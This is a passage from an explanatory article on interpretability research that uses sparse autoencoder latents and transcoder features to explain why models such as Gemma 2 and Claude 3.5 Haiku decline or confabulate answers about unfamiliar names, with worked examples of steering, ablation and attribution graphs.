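# Sparse autoencoder latents as explanations of refusal, entity knowledge and hallucination in language models

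## What sparse autoencoder latents are and when one explains a behaviour

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are neural networks trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. That activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. An SAE represents the list using a few active units, called latents, from a dictionary of many thousands. People can often say what a given latent responds to, such as French text or the titles of well-known films. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

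Several research groups have used latents to explain what a chat model does with a question it cannot or should not answer. Three such behaviours are knowledge refusal, confabulation and safety refusal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines knowledge refusal as declining to answer for lack of information rather than out of concern for safety. In the paper, Gemma 2, an open model from Google, declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. If it had made up a birth date and a home town, that would have been a confabulation, which is a fluent, confident, wrong answer given when the model lacks the fact. Hallucination is a broader term that also covers errors a model learns from bad or outdated training data. In a safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request, such as one for instructions for making a pipe bomb,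 even though it may well have the information.

A knowledge refusal and a safety refusal can look almost the same, since "I can't help with that" can express either. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, treat them as separate behaviours. They call the first knowledge abstention and include in it replies that reject the question's premise, such as an answer that no such player exists.

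### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind current chat models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model carries a running vector through its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has a few hundred numbers in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as a plain encoding of the token, and every layer then adds something to it. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at any depth is just a sum:

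stream after layer L = token encoding + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

Layers affect later layers only by adding vectors, so a researcher can add another vector partway through a run, and the later layers will process it as if an earlier layer had added it. Most of the experiments on refusal and hallucination depend on this.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of very small networks, starts from the observation that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, and that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models. It proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This does little harm as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*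 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, where one number stores two features. The number is +1 when one feature is present and −1 when the other is, so the scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear in one input in ten thousand.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also look mixed without it, because two features may have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. In either case, it is better to look for directions in the residual stream than to interpret its individual numbers.

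### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a residual-stream vector x into latent activations a, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into an approximation of x. In the version that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, and that the Gemma work relies on, the equations are:

a = JumpReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·a + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

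The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the constant offsets b and c. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it falls below the latent's own threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises each active latent, and λ sets its weight relative to the first.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, which a researcher has labelled "basketball", "cinema" and "unfamiliar name", with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8) respectively. The encoder uses the same directions, with no offsets and a threshold of 0.5 for every latent. On a token where x = (2, 0.3), the encoder computes 2 for basketball, 0.3 for cinema and −1.44 for unfamiliar name, so only the basketball latent fires. The reconstruction is (2, 0), the squared error is 0.09, and with λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.29. If the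 cinema latent also fired, the reconstruction would be perfect but the loss would rise to 0.40. On another token, where x = (−1.2, −1.6), only the unfamiliar-name latent fires, at a value of 2, and the reconstruction is exact. The stream's first coordinate changes for both basketball and unfamiliar names.

The threshold removes the stray 0.3 for cinema and would leave a genuine cinema reading of 2 unchanged. Earlier SAEs zeroed only negative values, so they would have kept the 0.3. An offset of −0.5 would have removed it, but would also have reduced the genuine reading to 1.5.

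Each latent therefore has an activation, which measures how strongly it fires on a token, and a direction, which is the column of D that it adds to the reconstruction. Real dictionaries have far more than three latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on Gemma 2 9B.

SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to find. Researchers label each latent afterwards, typically by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so the label is a guess that needs testing. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE from a different random start often preserves fewer than half of its latents, although frequent and clear-cut ones tend to survive. They also describe latents that miss some of the cases they appear to cover. For example, a latent for words starting with S may not fire on "short" because a more specific latent represents that word instead.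 An SAE's dictionary is therefore probably not the only workable way to decompose a model's activity.

A transcoder is closely related to an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, stress that the training target is the only difference. They also inspected 50 units of each kind from one small model without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. SAE latents describe what is in the stream at one point, while transcoder units approximate the computation that put it there, so researchers can trace how one unit contributes to another in a later layer. The AI company Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a unit can write to its own layer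 and to all later ones. Anthropic's researchers call these units features.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction d to the residual stream while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αd, where the researcher picks α. In the toy example, adding 4 times the unfamiliar-name direction to the basketball token moves x from (2, 0.3) to (−0.4, −2.9). This raises the unfamiliar-name latent to 2.56, above the 2 it reached without steering in the example. The basketball latent also falls to zero because the two directions are not perpendicular, and large steering additions usually have side effects like this.

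In ablation, the opposite operation, the researcher sets a latent's activation to zero, or subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along a direction, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider replacing the activation with its average value slightly better founded than setting it to zero, since zero has no special meaning for a model's activations.

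Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with those from another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten activations carry information about the landmark. What the experiment can find depends on the prompts. Patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate activations that carry information about the prompt's language.

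Patching can run in two directions, which can give different results. Copying a state from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, disabling either one changes nothing, and a researcher who only disabled components would conclude that neither mattered. Such redundancy occurs in practice, as some attention heads do little until another head fails and then make up for part of the lost effect, about 70 per cent by one estimate. If the behaviour needs both components together, restoring just one does nothing, so a researcher who only restored components one at a time would miss them.

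### Two simpler tools

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for may not need an SAE. The simplest alternative is the difference-in-means direction, which requires no training. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a typical method. It records the stream at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, averages each set, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one. Researchers can then steer with the direction or ablate it exactly as they would a latent's direction. But the direction also captures any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or topic.

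A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether the model's answer will be right. It learns one weight per dimension, adds a constant to the weighted sum of the activations, and turns the total into a probability. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. According to the 2021 review *Probing Classifiers*, researchers often read good accuracy as a sign that the information can be extracted from the activations. They prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might work out the property from information the model never uses that way. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. If two rare features are stored in one number, the best linear readout captures only half the variation in each, even though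 a simple non-linear rule recovers both almost perfectly.

The main argument for training an SAE is that, unlike both of these tools, it doesn't need labelled examples. The tools are also useful baselines. If subtracting two averages yields a direction that works as well, the SAE has added little to the explanation.

### Four claims about a latent

Someone who sees a latent fire on unfamiliar names might conclude that it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li split conclusions like this into four claims, from weakest to strongest.

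| Claim | What it says about the latent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | It tracks a concept | Compare its activations on labelled inputs, including new ones |
| Control | Pushing it changes the behaviour | Steer with it, and record how far the push went |
| Sufficiency | Its ordinary values are enough to produce the behaviour | Copy its value from a prompt where the model declines into a matched one where it answers |
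| Use | The model's own computation depends on it | Copy its value the other way, or disturb an earlier layer and see whether restoring the latent brings the behaviour back |

A latent can be associated with a behaviour without affecting it, because a network can carry information that no later layer uses. A latent that activates on unfamiliar names might represent such information.

Controlling a behaviour by steering a latent seems to be much better evidence that the latent explains it, but Che and Li require the steering to stay within the latent's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs. A push far beyond that range can change behaviour through any later computation that is sensitive to the direction, including computations that the latent never triggers in normal running. Researchers have often treated control as enough without this condition. The textbook *From Approximation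 to Emergence* (2026) states the common reading, that "steering suggests sufficiency in a context".

An explanation of why a model declined to answer about Wilson Brown must name something that was present on that run and, at its actual strength, affected the outcome. If copying an ordinary value of the latent into a prompt about a real player makes the model decline, that value is sufficient to cause a refusal. If removing the value from the Wilson Brown prompt makes the model answer, the refusal depended on it, so the model was using the latent. A latent can meet the criteria for association and control without meeting those for sufficiency or use.

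Either of the two stronger claims can hold without the other, for the same reasons that the two directions of patching can give different results. A latent with a working backup may pass the test of sufficiency yet seem dispensable when a researcher removes it, while one that needs a partner may fail that test yet seem necessary when removed. A weak result therefore limits what researchers can claim for the latent, but doesn't prove that it has no effect. Both claims are also matters of degree, and Che and Li measure each as a fraction of the natural difference in behaviour. Complete accounts are rare even for circuits, which are groups of connected components and much larger than a single latent. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variation.

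## Latents in Gemma 2 that detect known and unknown entities

The Wilson Brown example comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who tried to explain knowledge refusal with a few SAE latents. They posted their paper in November 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They argue that Gemma 2 has latents that detect whether the model can recall facts about a name, and that these latents influence whether it answers, declines or confabulates. Most of their experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small model with about two billion parameters. They repeated many of them on the larger Gemma 2 9B and on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

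All three models come in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version, which developers make by training the base model further on conversations. Developers also train the chat model to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents in the base models, then tested how those latents affect refusals in the chat models.

### Sorting names into known and unknown

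The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with a few attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They then had the base model complete sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared the completions with the database, allowing for small differences in wording. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer. They used half of the rest for training, a tenth for validation and the remainder for testing.

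Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that these labels contain errors in both directions. A model can guess an attribute of something it knows nothing about, such as the country of a city whose name looks Polish. It can also know an entity but fail on the particular attributes in the database. Requiring two right answers reduces the errors from lucky guesses, but less so for entities with many attributes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model guesses each attribute correctly one time in five. A player it knows nothing about, with three attributes, would be labelled "known" about 10 per cent of the time, and an equally unfamiliar movie, with six, about 34 per cent of the time.

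Random labelling errors make a latent look less accurate than it is. If a tenth of the entities in each group belonged in the other, a perfect detector of unfamiliar names would fire on 90 per cent of the "unknown" group and 10 per cent of the "known" group. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because a latent could score well by responding to whatever makes facts about some entities easier to guess. Discarding the in-between entities also excludes those the model has only partly learned about, where many confabulations may occur.

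### How the researchers chose two latents

For each entity, the researchers read the residual stream at the last token of the name, such as "James" in "LeBron James". Attention heads in the early layers copy information about the rest of the name to this position. To find out which latents fired there, they used the SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. They then gave each latent a separation score for each entity type:

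known-entity score = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

The unknown-entity score is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that fires on 70 per cent of unknown players and 15 per cent of known ones has an unknown-entity score of 0.55 for players. The score depends only on whether a latent fires, so a latent that fired on every name, but more strongly on unknown ones, would score zero.

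A latent that detects unfamiliar names in general should work for players, movies, cities and songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore picked the latent whose lowest score across these four types was highest. The invented unknown-entity scores below show how this rule affects the choice of latent.

| Latent | Players | Movies | Cities | Songs | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
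| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Latent A has the better average but is nearly useless for songs, so the rule selects latent B. The researchers also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2 per cent of randomly sampled tokens, because such a latent is probably not specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best separation scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off. The latents that work across all four entity types are concentrated in the middle layers, and the researchers found the same in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. Che and Li later retested the two chosen latents from Gemma 2 2B, which they identify as latent 7957 at layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 at layer 15 for unknown ones. In their test on 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated the two groups well (AUROC 0.874), and the unknown-entity latent did so only moderately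 (0.745).

### What makes the latents fire

The unknown-entity latent fires on altered names: "Michael Joordan", the movie "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The known-entity latent fires on the real versions. The researchers also looked at sentences about companies, apps and landmarks, and at sentences full of invented fantasy names. They concluded from these examples, without measuring firing rates, that the latents are not limited to the four entity types in the dataset.

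They did measure firing rates on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which the models should not know:

| Model | Unknown-entity latent fires | Known-entity latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The unknown-entity latent fires more often in all three models, as it should. But in both Gemma models it is inactive on almost half of the new songs, so an inactive latent is poor evidence that a model knows a name. The researchers note that some of the titles may occur in the training data, which could explain some of these cases.

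The tokens in famous names are also easier to predict than those in obscure ones. After "12 Angry", for example, a model assigns a high probability to "Men". The latents might therefore respond to predictability rather than to recall. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on web text and compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had assigned to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent, and the correlations were no higher in the other two models. The researchers concluded that predictability alone can't explain the latents.

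These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the latents fire so rarely. For a latent that is simply on or off, and is on for a fraction f of tokens, the correlation with probability is:

correlation = (difference in average probability ÷ standard deviation) × √(f(1 − f))

The known-entity latent fires on 0.6 per cent of tokens, so if we treat it as on or off, its standard deviation is about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 with predictability then means that the tokens it fires on are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, which is a large difference. The latent clearly doesn't just measure predictability, since it doesn't fire on most predictable tokens. But predictability could still explain part of the contrast between famous and obscure names. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable tokens would be a better test.

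### Steering the chat model

To test whether the latents affect refusals, the researchers turned their prompts into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered with a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens marking the end of the user's message. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any stock phrase on a list, such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

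Gemma 2 2B declined some of these questions without any steering. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction, it declined nearly all of them, for all four entity types. The steering also worked on a famous name. The unsteered model correctly said that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but the steered model replied that it could not provide "real-time information, including personal details like birthplaces". Counting refusals by stock phrases probably exaggerates the effect, however. When Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions, 92.3 per cent of the replies counted as refusals by this method, but only 79.0 per cent did when judged by a language model.

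Adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it turned the refusal about Wilson Brown into a confabulation that he was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. The evidence that this latent causes confabulation consists of such examples and the small average effect. The two latents' effects differ in size more than one would expect if they worked like opposite settings of one switch.

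The results for the larger models were similar but weaker. Llama 3.1 8B already declined many questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on questions about known entities. The unknown-entity direction made it decline more often, but the known-entity direction did not make it decline less often.

Steering strongly enough in any direction might make a chat model produce a stock apology, so the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. This control tests for the general effect of strong steering, but many directions related to doubt or apology might still produce refusals as effectively as the unknown-entity direction does. Testing that would require latents chosen for those meanings.

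The vectors added to the residual stream were large. The researchers used a validation set to choose strengths between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector at the layers concerned. If a stream vector has length 1 and the added vector has length 2 and is perpendicular to it, their sum has length √5, or about 2.2. The added vector then accounts for four fifths of the squared length, so the later layers are mostly processing the added vector.

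Ferrando and colleagues also show how the replies to one question change with the strength. They asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, whom Gemma 2 2B does not know:

| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Names Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Names Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Declines for lack of real-time information |
| 400 | Reports finding nothing about him |
| 500 | Calls him a professional soccer player |
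| 600 | Declines |
| 800 to 1,000 | Describes a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart" |

The model starts refusing only when the added vector's norm is nearly as large as the residual stream's, and even within the chosen range of steering strengths it does not always refuse. This result comes from one question, but it suggests that the near-total refusal rate depends on steering well outside the model's normal operating range. Che and Li later tested whether the latent has a similar effect at values within its natural range.

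### Removing the direction from the weights

The researchers also tested the reverse, by editing the model so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction. They applied weight orthogonalisation to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If d is the direction, scaled to length one, and each row of a matrix W is a vector that some component can write, the edit is:

W′ = W − W·d·dᵀ

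A component that used to write a vector w now writes w − (w·d)d, which is perpendicular to d. In the toy example with two dimensions, the unfamiliar-name direction was (−0.6, −0.8). A component that used to write (1, 0), the basketball direction, would now write (0.64, −0.48). The edit changes what the component writes for basketball because the two directions are not perpendicular.

After this edit, Gemma 2 2B declined far fewer questions about unknown entities, and refusals also fell in Llama. This is better evidence than the steering that the models rely on the direction, because the edit does not push the residual stream to extreme values. However, the explanation requires refusals to depend on the latent firing at the entity's name. The edit can't separate that effect from other uses of the direction, because it acts at every layer and every token, including the tokens of the reply.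 A chat model might, for example, use part of the direction for apologetic wording. The random latents were a control only for the steering, so it is unclear how much removing some other direction would reduce refusals.

### How the latents could interfere with recall

Ferrando and colleagues also propose a mechanism by which the latents could affect an answer. It builds on earlier work on how language models recall facts, which the researchers partly replicated in Gemma 2 with activation patching. They patched activations from a prompt about a known entity into one about an unknown entity and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known entity's attribute, for example from "Warriors" to "Lakers". Together with the earlier work, the results suggest that recall happens in this order:

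1. Early attention heads bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The early layers, especially their MLPs, add information about the entity there.
3. Later attention heads read the attribute that the prompt asks for and copy it to the prompt's final token.
4. The model predicts the next word from that final token.

In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 are two of the heads that extract attributes. They raise the scores of words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and words such as "Westfalen" and "Germany" for the German city of Detmold. On ordinary prompts, both heads attend more to the last token of a name when the name is known than when it is unknown.

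The researchers suggest that the entity latents help produce this difference. An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key from each earlier token. A closer match gives the earlier token a higher score, and the head copies more from it. The key is computed from the residual stream at the earlier token, so a latent that writes to the stream there can change the score. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a head attends to only two tokens, with a score of 3 for the name's last token and 2 for the other. The head converts scores to shares using exponentials, so the name gets e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73 per cent of the attention. If the unknown-entity latent lowered the name's score to 1, its share would fall to about 27 per cent, and the head would copy much less information about the entity.

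Steering changed attention as the proposal predicts. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a known name, the heads attended to that token less. Adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name had the opposite effect. To measure these changes across many heads, they compared the top latents with ten random latents on 100 prompts. They used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the strength used in the refusal tests. For each entity latent, the table gives the number of random latents that changed attention less by a statistically significant margin.

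| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B is a clear exception, although the second-ranked one did better, in 9 of 10 comparisons. The layer order also fits the proposal. In Gemma 2 2B, the two entity latents are at layers 13 and 15, after the early heads have assembled the name and before the extraction heads at layers 18 and 20.

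The attention experiments used sentences for the model to complete, and none of them tested whether lower attention makes a chat model decline. Lower attention could explain why a steered model fails to retrieve a fact about LeBron James, but it does not by itself explain why the model then declines, since a model that receives less information about an entity could just as well make something up. Reducing attention should also matter less for a truly unknown name, because there is little information to copy.

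### Asking the model whether it knows a name

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the latents also affect a model's answers about its own knowledge. They asked questions of the form "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." and measured the score for "Yes" as the next word minus the score for "No". Adding the unknown-entity direction to questions about known entities reduced this difference, and adding the known-entity direction to questions about unknown entities increased it slightly. They compared both effects with those of a random latent. They found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

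Even without steering, the model leaned towards "Yes" for unknown entities. A latent can therefore separate known from unknown names fairly well even when the model's yes-or-no answers are unreliable. The researchers suggest that the entity latents may be a form of self-knowledge, but caution that this self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts. They also found a separate latent for uncertainty just before the answer.

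### From the base model to the chat model

The SAEs in the refusal experiments were trained on the base model's activations on ordinary text, and the researchers also used the base model to choose the latents, yet the directions affect refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the base model could already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training connected this signal to refusal. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 confirms that its training included data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues see their result as support for the broader idea that chat training often repurposes existing mechanisms. If they are right, knowledge refusal may be only as reliable as the base model's recognition of names, and the chat model would tend to confabulate about an unfamiliar name that the base model's latents miss.

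This argument requires an SAE from the base model to describe the chat model reasonably well too. One test is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), this increased the loss by 0.863 for the Gemma 2 2B base model and 0.886 for the chat model, so the SAE worked almost equally well for both. *Gemma Scope* includes a similar test on Gemma 2 9B, in which SAEs from the base model did nearly as well on the chat model as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. But in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, transfer succeeded for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B and failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B (a different model from Gemma 2 2B).

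In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models, including Gemma 2 2B, focusing on tokens where the two residual streams pointed in clearly different directions, typically 13 to 17 per cent of the total. The base model's SAE could still reconstruct the chat model's activity on these tokens, but often with different latents. Of the latents active in either model, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. They concluded that chat training largely changes when existing latents fire. This supports the general idea of repurposing, although they tested its effect on behaviour only for safety refusals.

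Their result also means that a label from the base model may not fit the chat model. A latent that fires on unfamiliar names in the base model might respond to a broader or narrower set of inputs in the chat model. The steering experiments don't show whether it does, because they changed the latent's activation by such large amounts. To establish that chat training repurposed the unknown-entity latent, researchers would need to show that its ordinary activations in the chat model contribute to refusals.

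## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it can answer about a name

A model that detects an unfamiliar name still needs a way to turn that detection into a refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the route from the tokens of a name to the first word of the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They concluded that Haiku declines questions by default and that recognising a name switches this default off. If Haiku recognises the name but doesn't know the fact asked for, the default can still switch off, and Haiku then confabulates.

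The units in this study are not SAE latents but features of Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, which is what makes this kind of tracing possible.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the MLP output ŷ_ℓ, reconstructed from the features of that layer and all earlier ones, are:

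a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ)·a_1 + D(2→ℓ)·a_2 + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a_ℓ

As with an SAE, training penalises both bad reconstruction and active features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a rough copy of the original model, called the replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt by adding back the transcoder's error at each MLP and fixing the attention patterns and some rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected copy's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt.

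The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature t is a sum:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

input to t = sum of the contributions from earlier features, token encodings and errors

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, ending at the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune those with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

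### What the graph leaves out

The added errors make the copy's output exact, but nobody can interpret them. They enter the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a researcher tracing a chain of features backward has to stop at an error. In one example, a garbled request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the request's tokens were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what had activated the refusal features.

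Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also omits why an attention head attended to a particular token, though it includes the information the head copied from that token to another. Ferrando and colleagues proposed that the Gemma latents work partly by changing how much the model attends to a name. If Haiku has a similar mechanism, an attribution graph would not show it.

An exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the copy works like the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The effects differed more in later layers, especially in size. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers need to test by intervening on that model.

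Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample. They base their account of names and hallucination on four main prompts.

### A default and what inhibits it

The first prompt asks which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and requests a one-word answer. Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. But when Lindsey and colleagues gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". Training on ordinary text would be expected to produce such a guess, because the name of a sport usually follows those words. The researchers therefore looked for what prevents the guess in a conversation.

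They built a graph for the first token of the apology, "I", and found these links:

1. Features that fire broadly on conversations between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. In other text, the "can't answer" features fire where an assistant questions a premise or reports that it lacks information.
2. The tokens of Batkin's name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which also activate the "can't answer" features.
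3. The "can't answer" features raise the score of "I". They outweigh a parallel route in which features related to sport favour naming one.

Refusal is the default because the format of a conversation is enough to activate the "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. The "unknown name" features also seem to be active by default, since a first name helps activate them whether or not the model knows the person.

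The second prompt is the same question about Michael Jordan, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which fire when someone asks the assistant about things it probably knows. Both groups inhibit the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were at 10 per cent or less of their level on the Batkin prompt.

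Some made-up numbers show how a default and an inhibition combine. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives input from three groups:

| Group | Weight | Activation for Batkin | Activation for Jordan | Activation with no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | +1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unknown name | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known answer | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Input to "can't answer"** | | **4** | **−1** | **3** |

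The feature fires for Batkin but not for Jordan. It also fires when neither of the other groups is active, because the assistant group alone takes it past the threshold.

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so a graph of the Jordan prompt would omit the "can't answer" features even though their inactivity lets the model answer. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts and tracking features that were active on either. Ameisen and colleagues use this circuit as an example of how researchers using attribution graphs can miss a suppressed feature unless they already suspect it matters.

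The evidence also supports some labels better than others. The "unknown name" features fire consistently on last names, and the researchers chose that label because of the features' place in the circuit. The researchers did not measure how often the features fire on large sets of known and unknown names, as Ferrando and colleagues did for the Gemma latents.

### Pushing each group of features

Lindsey and colleagues then set the activation of each of these groups in Haiku itself to a multiple of its ordinary value, using negative multiples to inhibit the group. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. The table gives the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

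| Person | Group and strength | Most likely replies |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | No change | Start of an apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer, +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, start of an apology 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer, −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown name, −20× | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | No change | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer, +20× | Start of an apology 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
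| Jordan | Known answer, −20× | Start of a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | Unknown name, +20× | Basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin prompt replaced the apology with a guess, as expected from the circuit. On the Jordan prompt, activating the "can't answer" features made an apology the most likely reply. Inhibiting the "known answer" features produced odd words, which suggest uncertainty, instead of the usual apology.

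In the last experiment, Haiku still answered "Basketball" when the researchers steered the "unknown name" features to 20 times their ordinary activation. The "can't answer" features stayed at about 8 per cent of the level they reach for Batkin. This contradicts the simple explanation that "unknown name" features activate "can't answer" features, because a strong enough push on the first group should then eventually outweigh the inhibition from the "known answer" group. The researchers report that stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

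They also acknowledge that the strengths are high compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. A transcoder feature can't have a negative activation when the model runs normally, so every negative setting in the table is outside its natural range. By Che and Li's criteria, the experiments show that the features can control the reply, but not that their ordinary values are sufficient for a refusal or that the model depends on them.

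The attribution graph partly fills this gap because it measures contributions at ordinary activations, but it does so in the corrected copy, with the original's attention held fixed. The interventions act on the original model, but at extreme strengths. A stronger test would copy the "known answer" group's ordinary activations from the Jordan prompt to the Batkin prompt in Haiku itself and check whether the apology disappears.

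The intervention method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations before a chosen layer fixed, so in those layers the effect of one feature on another must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's replies, which the method does not guarantee.

### A familiar name and the wrong paper

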